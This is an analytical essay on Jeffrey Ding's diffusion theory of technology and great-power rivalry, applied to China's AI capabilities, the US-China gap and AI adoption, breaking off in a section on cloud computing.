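# Jeffrey Ding on China's AI capabilities, AI adoption and the US-China AI race

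## How new technologies change the balance of power, according to Ding

Historians and political scientists have long tied the rise of great powers to technological revolutions. Britain pulled ahead of its rivals as its industry mechanized in the late eighteenth century, and the United States overtook Britain about a century later with new ways of manufacturing. Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to matter as much, and the United States and China each want to come out ahead. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country gains most by spreading a technology through its whole economy over decades, and that inventing it first matters much less.

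Ding was born in Shanghai and comes from Iowa. He studied at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar and received his doctorate there in 2021, according to GovAI's *Book Talk* (2024). He worked as a researcher at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, when it was part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. As an intern at the centre in 2017, he started ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing about AI. He told The Wire China that much of his thinking about China's weaknesses came from those Chinese sources. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) won the 2025 Lepgold Prize for the best book in international relations.

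### The terms of the theory

The theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) takes its definition of these technologies from economists. Such a technology keeps improving for a long time, has many kinds of use in many industries, and delivers most of its benefit only after other technologies and the way people organize work have changed to suit it.

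This excludes many technologies. Screws are used in nearly every industry but do only one job, so they lack variety of use. Aircraft are dual-use, with both civilian and military applications, but their engines have few uses beyond flight. Electric cars are a large and important industry, but their only purpose is transport. In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an interview with the Washington think tank EIG, Ding offered a rough test: advances in AI will transform electric cars, while advances in electric cars do little for AI.

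Ding then separates two national abilities that most rankings of technological power fail to distinguish. *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*, his 2024 essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, defines innovation capacity as a country's ability to produce advances that are new to the world, and diffusion capacity as its ability to spread and adopt advances after they first appear. Ding counts the first practical application of an invention, including bringing it to market, as part of innovation. Diffusion comes afterwards, as ordinary firms adopt the invention. Export success is also distinct from diffusion, since Japan's television sales to the United States were no sign that small Japanese firms had started to keep their records on computers.

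Ding lists several influences on a country's diffusion capacity, among them wealth, competition and common technical standards, but he concentrates on skill infrastructure, meaning the education, training and professional institutions that give many ordinary engineers and workers the skills a general-purpose technology needs. A country can have superb laboratories and still lack this infrastructure. When widespread adoption is the goal, he writes in the book, "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most." Engineering disciplines matter because they turn scattered know-how into standard practice, which people of average talent can learn.

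### The rival account

In his doctoral thesis, Ding (2021) contrasted this theory with what he called the standard explanation, the leading-sector account. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes a summary of that account by Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University: great powers have become hegemons "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors." Ding explained the mechanism to The Wire China by comparing a country to a firm with a new smartphone. The country can briefly sell the phone worldwide at monopoly prices. By the time other countries produce their own versions and end the monopoly, it has reinvested its profits and grown.

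Leading-sector theorists expect the gains from a new technology to come early, and the advantage to go to the country that invents it first and keeps its rivals out. Ding thinks no country can do that in a field as broad as electricity or AI, so he expects the advantage to go to the country that adopts the technology most widely. He also expects the gains to come late, because an economy has to reorganize itself before it can benefit from a general-purpose technology. Leading-sector theorists expect growth in a few spectacular industries, while Ding expects it in many, including dull ones such as warehousing and office work.

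These differences make the theories testable. A country that dominated the new industries of its day and still failed to take the lead would be evidence for Ding's theory. He cites two, Germany before the First World War and Japan in the 1980s.

### How the United States overtook Britain

During the Second Industrial Revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, Britain, Germany and the United States competed for industrial leadership. Germany led in chemicals, one of the period's major new industries. The United States was so far from the scientific frontier that it sent its best chemistry students to Germany for their doctorates. A leading-sector theorist would have expected Germany to become the leading industrial power.

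American strength lay in machine tools, the machines that cut and shape wood and metal. Better tools let factories make parts precisely enough to be interchangeable, so the owner of a broken musket could replace one part and keep the gun. Manufacturers then used the method for other products, including sewing machines and bicycles, and it became known as the American system of manufactures. Ding argues that American firms adopted these machines more eagerly and in more industries than firms elsewhere, not that the American machines were more advanced.

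To do that they needed people who could set up and run the machines. Ding told Schneider, in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, that American engineers had closer ties to entrepreneurs and research institutions than their rivals did, and that mechanical engineering in the United States was more practical. The land-grant universities, public colleges that the federal government endowed with land, helped by teaching the subject across the country, well beyond the elite schools. The result was a wide base of mechanical engineers and a productivity burst in the late nineteenth century. By 1914 the United States had overtaken Britain in output per head as well as in the size of its economy. Germany, despite its chemists, never led in productivity.

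Ding's argument about the Second Industrial Revolution rests on machine tools because the dates don't fit electricity, which he pairs with that revolution when he speaks loosely. Electric motors supplied slightly less than 5 percent of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899, and electricity's full effect on productivity came in the 1920s, after the United States had already passed Britain. Choosing machine tools is reasonable, but Ding does so with a century of hindsight.

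### Britain and Japan

Ding makes a similar argument about Britain between 1760 and 1840. The conventional account treats cotton textiles as the leading sector, but he gives more weight to cheap iron and the slow spread of machinery through the rest of the economy. He notes that France produced many of the major inventions of the time, but Britain had more people with a working knowledge of applied mechanics, some of whom learned it at night lectures in mechanics' institutes. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that in his book he was examining whether and how technology helped Britain become the economic leader, rather than trying to explain Britain's rise in general.

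Japan is the more telling case because it never overtook the United States as expected. By the 1980s Japanese firms held dominant shares of the markets for consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and Japanese productivity had climbed from about 30 percent of the American level to 90 or 95 percent (Ding has given both figures in interviews). Productivity stalled in the 1990s. Ding argues that Japan computerized much more slowly than the United States, above all in services, because it had too few software engineers. Its education ministry controlled the curriculum centrally and built a few centers of excellence, while American universities set their own courses and the country drew in foreign students and engineers. He grants in the interview with Schneider that fiscal and monetary policy also contributed to the stall, so the case shows that dominance in leading sectors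 was not enough, but is weaker evidence for his account of what Japan lacked.

### How long the gains take

The best-documented delay is in factories. The first industrial dynamo dates from the 1870s. Early adopters replaced the central steam engine, which drove a system of shafts and belts, with a large electric motor, and saved very little. The gains came only in the 1920s, once factories had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work. Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that they were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity boom came in the following decade. Economists do not fully agree even on electricity. Ding and Dafoe cite one study of five industrial countries that questions whether electrification raised manufacturing productivity, and a later one, based on patents, that finds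 it did.

*Engines of Power*, a 2023 journal article, extends the argument to armed forces. Ding and Dafoe dated four stages in two military uses of electricity: the underlying invention, a military's first acquisition of the equipment, its first use in war, and its adoption as standard. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. British warships carried wireless telegraphy by 1900, and navies first used it in war in 1904, but on the eve of the First World War the Royal Navy still had only a patchy global network. Germany gave its air force a complete set of radio equipment in 1938, fifty years after Hertz's demonstration. Some of the delay was social. The US Navy could have had radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to absorb it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. The study's other example, the electric firing of guns, is weaker evidence.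 For armies it relies on the minigun, an electrically powered machine gun of the 1950s, and one specialized weapon is a poor guide to how fast armies in general took up electricity.

Ding and Dafoe also asked which militaries benefit from general-purpose technologies. They use Russia as a counterexample to the argument, made by Drezner and others, that these technologies narrow the gap between militaries because they come from private industry and spread quickly to laggards. Russia's military jammed Japanese radio in 1904, the first electronic warfare on record, and it paid for research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few electrical engineers. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had twenty-five telephones. The Germans intercepted its radioed marching orders and took 100,000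 prisoners.

To check whether Russia lagged simply because it was poor or its officers were hostile to new equipment, Ding and Dafoe compare submarines, which were new at the same time but have few uses. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, with 18 boats before the war, some as good as any abroad. This makes general backwardness a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a poor country can build a few good submarines more easily than it can wire an army. Ding and Dafoe also caution against generalizing from a single case.

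They estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the machine learning advances of the early 2010s, its main military effects might not appear until around the 2050s. They add that this delay may be shrinking with each new general-purpose technology. The central dispute over Ding's policy advice is now whether AI will break the pattern altogether.

### What the theory predicts for AI

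Ding classes AI as a general-purpose technology because it keeps improving and very different industries already use it. He also relies on early data on patents and job advertisements. Machine learning patents are cited in a much wider range of fields than biotechnology patents, and inventors who cite a patent are probably building on its technology. Job advertisements that ask for AI skills come from a similarly wide range of industries. Ding told EIG that people should be humble about the classification, since much the same was said about nanotechnology twenty years ago.

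If Ding is right about AI, productivity across the economy should rise decades after the breakthroughs, as he told Wang (2025) in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*. The country that gains most should be the one with the most people able to adapt an existing model to a hospital or a warehouse, wherever the best model comes from. In the book, he judged the United States better placed in this respect than China, which he thinks has a diffusion deficit. If he is right, AI should also matter more to armed forces through communications, logistics, intelligence and factory output than through autonomous weapons.

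Ding's prediction about people, that adoption depends on engineers, is the one AI itself is most likely to undermine. Cardiff Garcia, who interviewed him for EIG, asked what happens if applying AI takes skills other than engineering. Ding agreed that it might, and that with AI agents, adoption could depend largely on communicating well. He still expects engineers to set the standard practices that make adoption easy for everyone else. But if the software does much of the adapting, the number of engineers will be less useful for predicting who adopts AI than it was for computers.

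### Objections from reviewers

A recurring complaint in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on the book in the journal *Asia Policy*, is that Ding's argument relies on hindsight. Drezner finds Ding persuasive about the past but of limited use for the future, because nobody can tell beforehand which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, make the same objection to his account of institutions, arguing that he recognizes an effective skill infrastructure by the diffusion that followed it.

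Ding replied that patent data can be used, if imperfectly, to identify likely general-purpose technologies before they have their full effect, which answers much of Drezner's point. On institutions, he conceded that he had not specified which arrangements work. He wrote that their form has changed, from night lectures to computer science degrees, but that they have always served to widen the base of engineering skill. This is harder to accept as it stands, because a historian who knows which country won can usually find some institution there that did so. Measuring skills separately from adoption would solve this problem. Ding attempts this for computers in the book, with a statistical comparison of software engineering training and computerization across many countries, but he has no comparable evidence for the nineteenth-century cases.

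David Kang, of the University of Southern California, doubts that Japan's experience tests Ding's theory. In the same roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, he argues that a country with about a third of America's population (Ding puts it nearer half) was never going to match the American economy, whatever it did with computers. China, with four times the population, needs only a quarter of American output per head to do so. Ding answered that Japan's GDP reached 71 percent of America's in the early 1990s, against around 65 percent for China today, and that a great power needs an efficient economy as well as a large one. The figures show that Japan was a serious challenger, but Kang's point about China still holds, since it could have the larger economy while staying well behind in efficiency. Whether that would count as overtaking the United States depends on how one defines power.

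Drezner's remaining objection is that the book is "devoid of politics." New technologies create losers who resist them, and few politicians will spend money on a benefit that arrives in thirty years. Ding accepts that the politics needs more study and suggests one reason it is difficult: the gains from diffusion are spread across many groups, while support for a favored industry benefits a small group that will lobby for it. He is less receptive to the idea that this counts against the theory. He wrote that his job was to find out how technological revolutions affect the rise and fall of great powers, and he leaves policy to policymakers.

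## How capable Chinese AI is: from the 2018 index to DeepSeek and after

Ding was measuring Chinese AI before he published his theory of diffusion. His view has hardly changed since 2018. He thinks China is behind the United States but copies quickly. The evidence on how far behind China is has changed a great deal, mostly in China's favor.

### China's 2017 plan

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan called for China's AI industry to match those of the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead the world in some fields by 2025, and for China to be the main center of AI innovation by 2030. It also set an output target for the "core" AI industry at each date, rising from 150 billion yuan (about $22.5 billion) in 2020 to 1 trillion yuan in 2030. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) compared the 2020 target with a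 market-research estimate of about 15 billion yuan for 2017, which implied tenfold growth in three years.

Ding thought foreigners misread the State Council's AI plan as the start of China's AI effort and as proof that Beijing was running a single strategy from the top. A national plan of 2016 had already put AI sixth on a list of 69 tasks, and the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council published its plan. He also found ministries competing for control. An earlier plan had told four agencies to promote AI. The State Council's plan put the implementation office under the science ministry and left out the other three, but by the time the office opened, fifteen government bodies shared the work. Meanwhile, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were setting up laboratories abroad to recruit for themselves.

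The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly describes central and local governments promoting AI in this period while hardly regulating it, but gives more weight to state planning, which had gained credibility from China's success in 5G. The two accounts are close, since Ding accepts that the central government guides the effort, and local governments that rush to fund the priorities Beijing has signaled are still following Beijing.

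### The AI Potential Index

Many people in 2018 also believed that China was winning an AI arms race. To test this, Ding built the AI Potential Index. He chose four drivers of AI development and looked for figures on each country's share of the world total. He averaged the figures within each driver, then averaged the four drivers with equal weight. A country with a score of 100 would have all of the world's AI capability.

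| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | Semiconductor production (2015); funding for makers of reprogrammable chips (2017) | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users (2016) | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference (2015) | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial ecosystem | AI companies (2017); investment in them (2012–2016); startup funding (2017) | 25.9 | 41.1 |
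| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

China led only in data. Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer, argued that data would outweigh everything else, so Ding worked out how much more it would have to count for China to match the United States. If the other three drivers each have a weight of 1 and data has a weight of *w*, the two countries tie when 20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6, which gives a *w* of about 5.2. (Ding used a less direct calculation and reported "over four times.") He also measured data by phone users, a crude substitute, because he could not find a figure for the American share of the world's data.

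The commercial score does not reflect how suddenly China's share of AI funding grew. China received 6.6 percent of the world's investment in AI companies from 2012 to 2016, but 48 percent of the funding for AI startups in 2017 alone, more than the United States. If the 2017 figure had been the only commercial measure, China would have scored about 23 and the United States about 32, a much smaller American lead than in the actual index.

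China's hardware score, by contrast, is probably too high, because the index doesn't measure graphics processors (GPUs). Ding wrote that GPUs were the best chips for training AI, and that none of China's ten leading chipmakers specialized in them, compared with four of America's ten. The index counts funding for makers of reprogrammable chips, which have since mattered far less than GPUs to large AI models.

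Ding called the index a first cut and warned readers not to rely on the exact numbers. It adds up resources and doesn't measure how good either country's AI systems were. By its count, the United States had roughly twice China's share of the inputs in about 2017. Axios' *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018) treated the scores as a measure of quality, a reading Ding had invited by writing that China's capabilities were about half of America's. He told Axios that "some of the rhetoric about China's AI advances has been overblown."

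Elsewhere in the report, Ding made an observation that has held up better than the index. He wrote that Chinese researchers could quickly replicate the most advanced algorithms developed anywhere, but did less of the fundamental research that produces new ones.

### The fast follower

In June 2019 Ding gave the same judgment to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, testifying that China was not poised to overtake the United States in AI. He said the United States had structural advantages in the quality of its research and talent, in the basic layers of the industry such as chips, and in important subfields. His argument now relied on quality, which the index mostly could not measure.

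In June 2023, Ding wrote about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess," a *Foreign Affairs* article with Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University, and Jenny Xiao, an investor and AI researcher. Chinese researchers had told them that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind American ones. The three writers also thought Chinese laboratories relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting research published abroad. They compared China to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did.

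They were answering an argument, then common in Congress and the AI industry, that regulating AI in the United States would hand the lead to China. They replied that the American lead was large enough to allow some regulation, and that a slower United States would also mean a slower China. Chinese companies also faced burdens, including their own government's censorship and American limits on chip sales. Draft Chinese rules from April 2023 would have made companies responsible for the truth of what their chatbots wrote.

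*How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024), a report by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, concluded, however, that it was "only a matter of time" before China caught up with or passed the United States.

### What Ding learns from Chinese sources

Readers of Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, vote on a list of Chinese articles, and he or a guest translates the winner and adds an introduction that explains who wrote it and where he disagrees. *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* is a translation of an editorial from the *Beijing Cultural Review* that won its vote by a record margin. The editorial presented the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that progress in AI does not require vast capital. Ding thought some of its comparisons were crude, but he published it because the journal is an influential outlet for Chinese liberal intellectuals.

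Ding was already working this way in 2018, and it let him correct several mistaken beliefs among English-language readers. The State Council's targets were for gross output, which measures what an industry produces and includes its sales to other industries, but some English reports had described them as the size of the AI market. Ding then blurred this distinction himself by comparing the 2025 target with forecasts of the world AI market. In a book that he translated in part, researchers from Tencent and a government institute complained that many AI applications would be "water without a source" unless the state released more of its data. Westerners had often assumed that Chinese companies had all the data they wanted.

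The same book corrected the belief that nobody in China discussed the dangers of AI. One chapter went through the Asilomar principles, guidelines that AI researchers drew up in California in 2017, and called for "strong regulations." But Ding noted that only one of the more than 150 people at the Asilomar meeting worked at a Chinese institution.

Translations are good evidence of what Chinese specialists think but weaker evidence of how capable Chinese AI is. For example, a company that wants government data has a reason to say it has too little, and a scientist who wants funding has a reason to say that China is behind.

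### DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Mok writes in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price. On January 27 the American chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value. DeepSeek had matched o1 about four months after OpenAI first showed it in September 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the lag of two or three years that Ding, Toner and Xiao had reported in 2023.

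Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded with an essay that month. He warned that AI smarter than almost all humans could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that China might take a commanding lead even if its models were only as good as America's. Ding published a rebuttal and returned to the subject sixteen months later, when Anthropic made a similar case. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding (2026) objected to Amodei's timetable and to the assumption that a country with equally good models would be equally good at using them. He did not claim that Chinese models were far behind, and his argument no longer depended on a wide gap.

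DeepSeek's next major model, V4, came out on April 24, 2026. Willison's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) described it as almost at the frontier and much cheaper than its rivals. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training, and was probably the largest open-weight model at the time. Trivium China, in *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026), judged V4 clearly behind the leading American models and not obviously ahead of its Chinese rivals. Insiders quoted in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* described a serious training failure in mid-2025, when the company was adapting to different chips. They said DeepSeek had put off work on generating images and other media mainly because it was short of computing power and cash.

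Ding headlined his *ChinAI Newsletter* issue on V4 "DeepSeek as Road Builder," and three weeks later he ran another on the company's "Huawei-like" mission. The comparison to a road builder is fair, because DeepSeek gives away its models for others to build on. It also suits Ding's theory, because a road's value depends on how much people use it.

### The size of the gap

DeepSeek's own paper put V4 three to six months behind the best models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). CFR also cited an estimate that the American lead was about seven months and perhaps growing. In July, Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026), in the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the lead was shrinking. That month's dispute was over Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company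 Moonshot AI.

The latest figures are from the end of 2026. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) used benchmark scores to place Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model, about three months behind the best public closed models. The research group Epoch AI (October 2026) put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. These figures measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show a trend. One possible reason for the larger gap in cybersecurity is that developers can target well-known general benchmarks more easily than hacking skill.

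Both comparisons leave out any models that companies in either country have not made available to the public. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects that China's most powerful models will not stay free to download. If he is right, the gap for open-weight models will start to exaggerate how far behind China is.

The gap in ability also depends on how fast models are improving, not only on how many months behind a country is. Suppose the best models double in some ability every four months. A country six months behind then has about 35 percent of the leader's level. If doubling takes two years, the same country has about 84 percent. So if progress were speeding up, China could stay three months behind for years while the practical difference grew.

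"Fast follower" is still a reasonable description of China, though the emphasis now belongs on "fast." ITIF was right about the direction, but on these measures China has not caught up. One reason is a shortage of computing power. At a May 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, named it as the one thing holding back China's top laboratories, according to a leaked transcript covered in Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* points out that the shortage also pushes Chinese companies toward other goals, such as getting more out of each chip. A ranking of the most capable models therefore captures only part of what these companies are trying to do.

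The 2023 argument about regulation has held up less well. When the American lead was two or three years, a rule that delayed new American models by three months would have used up little of it. By Raschka's measure, the same delay would now use up the whole lead, unless Chinese laboratories slowed down too. Ding, Toner and Xiao's argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether Chinese progress still relies on American progress.

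### Distillation

American companies and officials say it does, because Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. A developer collects answers from a stronger model, usually through the paid service that lets other software use it, and trains a weaker model to predict them (Interconnects, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*). Anthropic (2026) argued in May that Chinese laboratories had stayed close only through talent, loopholes in the export controls and large-scale "distillation attacks."

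Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then made a more specific accusation. He said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, using a platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. The Algorithmic Bridge's *White House's Response to China Lacks Confidence in America* objected that he had offered no evidence. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the American reaction to unease about China's advances, especially its open-source models.

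Ding lists Anthropic's claim among seven assumptions he considers unfounded, but he deals with it only in a footnote. He recommends an article by Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, on how Anthropic's broad language could hurt American AI developers. He adds that a company that had recently paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating books may not be the right one to complain. Both points are fair, but neither bears on whether Chinese laboratories depend on distillation. The claim is also awkward for Ding, because in 2023 he and his co-authors argued that Chinese AI leaned heavily on foreign work. If Anthropic is right, distillation is a new form of that dependence.

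Distillation can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek designed a new architecture for V4 and trained it on unfamiliar chips, and a laboratory can learn from another model's answers without learning how to do either. The length of the gap doesn't show how much distillation matters, because laboratories would always be some months behind whether they had to wait for each American release to copy it or worked independently with too few chips. The difference would show if American companies kept their best models private for a year or more. Laboratories that relied on distillation would then fall further behind, while independent ones would keep closing in.

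## How well China puts AI to use

Chinese companies can train models that are only months behind the best American ones, so Ding's doubts about China are now mostly about how well it uses them. He argues that China has a diffusion deficit, meaning it is much better at producing advances than at spreading them through its economy. But many of his figures are several years old, and Chinese use of AI has grown very fast since he collected them.

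### The diffusion deficit

Ding made the general argument in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, a 2024 article in the *Review of International Political Economy* that first appeared online in 2023. He uses two historical cases to show that measures of innovation can mislead. Before the First World War, they would have understated the strength of the United States because it still trailed Germany in science. After the Second World War, analysts who looked only at Soviet science overestimated the Soviet Union, which produced impressive research but spread the results poorly.

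In Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), Ding said that innovation and diffusion often go together, since the country that invents a technology has a head start in using it, but that latecomers sometimes adopt a technology faster than its pioneers do. He cited an estimate that 93 percent of the growth in rich countries' total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labor and capital) comes from knowledge that originated abroad. He also cited a study in which the spread of information about new products and processes tracked later productivity more closely than research spending and patents did.

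To measure the deficit, Ding used the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization ranks countries on many indicators. He sorted the indicators into two groups, innovation capacity and diffusion capacity. The first includes the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms, and the second includes the strength of links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's rankings within each group, so a lower number is better.

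| | Average rank, innovation capacity | Average rank, diffusion capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |

China ranks almost level with the United States on innovation but about 20 places below it on diffusion. However, the United States also ranks 15 places lower on diffusion than on innovation, which suggests that some of China's 33-place drop comes from the choice of indicators. A very large country has an advantage when an index measures only its three best universities or firms, but not when it measures the typical business. Many large middle-income countries might therefore seem to have a diffusion deficit. Comparing China with equally rich countries would show how much of its deficit is due to income and how much to Chinese institutions. This matters for Ding's forecast, because a deficit caused by low income should shrink as China grows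 richer.

### Ding's case that AI will spread slowly

In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding applies the argument to AI, starting with how China took up earlier information technologies. He grants that mobile payments and high-speed rail spread quickly, but says businesses were slower to adopt digital factories, industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software. According to a 2020 report, fewer than a tenth of small and medium-sized firms had begun projects that used data-based predictions to improve their business. China ranked 83rd on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States, but that ranking comes from a 2017 report. Robots are no longer a good example, because by 2023 China had more industrial robots per manufacturing worker than the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

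Ding relies most on evidence from cloud computing, in which firms rent computing power and software over the internet. In 2018 the average cloud adoption rate among American firms was over 85 percent, more than double the Chinese rate. He blames government policy for part of the difference. Censorship and rules about where companies may store data made it hard for small Chinese businesses to use foreign services such as Dropbox, and large state-owned companies hesitated to hand their data to an outside provider. In May 2026 Ding still put China's cloud adoption, across all businesses, at half the American rate. He gave no year for that comparison, and the figures he does date in his essay and testimony are from 2018, so they may be out of date.

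Ding expected censorship to slow generative AI too. The draft rules of April 2023 would also have required developers to verify that their training data was true, which is close to impossible for a model trained on much of the internet. The government later relaxed some of the rules. Hundreds of millions of Chinese people have since started using chatbots, so the rules did not stop AI from reaching the public, though they may have affected its quality.

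The shortage of engineers matters more to Ding's theory. He told the Senate committee that 29 Chinese universities met a basic standard for AI education in 2020–21, compared with 159 in the United States. A university met the standard if it employed at least one researcher who had published a paper at a leading AI conference. The count is useful because it measures how widely a country spreads its AI expertise, which a list of the best universities does not. But it is an odd measure of a university's ability to train ordinary engineers, who don't need a teacher with a conference paper.

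Chinese universities have improved at research since then. Ding took his count from CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their publications. VnExpress' *China's Tsinghua University named world's best for AI* reports that the site's 2026 AI ranking put Tsinghua first and Carnegie Mellon third, with six Asian and four American universities in places 11 to 20. The top 20 doesn't show whether China's weaker universities have also caught up, and repeating Ding's count with 2026 data would be a better test of that.

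As more direct evidence on skills, Ding writes that China had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and that its labor ministry reported a shortage of 5 million. Universities nationwide quickly adopted an AI major after the education ministry approved it in 2018, but a white paper by Baidu and Zhejiang University found that many lacked the computing power and data to give students practical experience. From 2015 to 2019, the United States also produced more than twice as many AI papers written jointly by university and company researchers as China did.

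The essay also cites a 2023 report by Leiphone, a Chinese technology outlet, which found that many industrial companies "do not really use large models." The models performed poorly on specialized industrial tasks, adapting them cost too much, and buyers had no good way to compare them. Ding acknowledges that other countries had similar trouble. In a 2024 Reuters Institute survey of six countries, only 7 percent of American respondents and 1 percent of Japanese ones used ChatGPT daily. The survey did not include China, so it shows that adoption was at an early stage in other countries too, but not whether China was behind them.

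Ding links all this to China's slowing economy. Growth in total factor productivity fell from 2.8 percent a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7 percent in the decade after. This slowdown is why the spread of AI matters so much to China, but it is weak evidence of a diffusion deficit, because Ding attributes it to wasteful spending on infrastructure and productivity growth slowed in many other countries too.

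### Military use

Ding disputes the view, held by many American officials, that China has a great advantage in putting AI to use because the Communist Party can direct private companies to share what they make with the armed forces, a policy known as military-civil fusion. He does so in "The Best of Both Worlds?", a paper that he described in May 2026 as forthcoming in *Security Studies*. He notes that American policymakers and researchers increasingly think China is far ahead in combining civilian and military industry, while Chinese assessments find China far behind the United States.

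To try to settle this, Ding measured how much the two sectors share through four channels: research and development, technology and technical know-how, infrastructure, and financial investment. He checked the measure against past assessments of the Soviet Union before applying it to China. He found that China "lags significantly behind the U.S." in using the same technologies, facilities and personnel efficiently for both military and industrial purposes. As an example, he writes in the newsletter that the American military probably leads the world in using private technology firms to adopt cloud computing.

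If Ding is right, there is much less reason to believe that China would get more military power than the United States from equally good models. But the paper measures how well two sectors share resources in general, and an army can adopt a particular AI system quickly even when that sharing is inefficient. In Ding and Dafoe's study, for example, Russia's military before the First World War was backward but did well with submarines.

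### "AI+" and the newer figures

In August 2025 the State Council set out an "AI+" initiative to bring AI into six areas, including scientific research, industry and government. It called for smart devices, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) and similar applications to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. That October the Communist Party's Central Committee asked for more use of AI in industry, culture, public health and social governance under the next five-year plan, The Wire China reported. The new targets are about adoption, unlike the main goals of the 2017 plan, so Beijing now seems to share Ding's view of its importance.

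It is easier to report that an adoption target has been met than to get factories to use AI well. A "penetration rate" could count a plant that has reorganized its production around AI, but it could also count one that has only put a chatbot on its website. Local officials who have to reach 70 percent have good reason to include both kinds of plant.

China Innovation Watch (2026) reports that AI penetration in Chinese industry rose from 9.6 percent to 47.5 percent in a single year, according to data from the research firm IDC that China's state planning agency cited. The figure probably counts companies that have started to use AI somewhere, since deep use of electricity in industry took decades. In 2025 about one American firm in ten told the US Census Bureau, which asks a stricter question, that it had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The two figures cover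 different kinds of firms and different kinds of use, so they don't show that China is almost five times ahead.

*China's AI takes off* (2026), a briefing from the National University of Singapore, also contradicts Ding. It describes "pervasive adoption" in industries such as gaming and robotics, which it credits to a national computing network, very large data centers and a growing chip design industry. But gaming and robotics companies typically adopt new software early, and Ding's theory is about later adopters, such as warehouses and offices.

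The evidence on individuals is better, and it is less favorable to Ding. The China Internet Network Information Center, a government body, counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, 142 percent more than a year earlier. China Innovation Watch puts this at 42.8 percent of people in China, against 54.6 percent in the United States. The comparison probably exaggerates the American lead, because the Chinese percentage is a share of the whole population, including small children and the very old. The American one matches a figure the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published for August 2025, which covered only people aged 18 to 64. China has roughly 900 million people of those ages. If four-fifths of the Chinese users were among them, the Chinese rate would be about 53 percent, close to the American one.

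Ding warned against confusing casual experiments with serious adoption, and neither percentage separates people who use AI all day at work from those who tried it twice. The Wire China notes that the leading Chinese models have fewer regular users than the leading American ones, although American chatbots also draw users from most of the world. China seems to have nearly caught up in the number of people who use AI, but the evidence on firms is too poor to say who is ahead. We would learn much more from a survey of which tasks firms in both countries had given to AI in the past week.

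### Whether cloud computing still predicts AI use

Ding chose cloud computing as an indicator because a company that keeps its records and software in the cloud can easily connect an AI model to them. A company with paper files, or with programs on a few old computers, has to modernize first. This was a good argument when using AI meant building a custom system.

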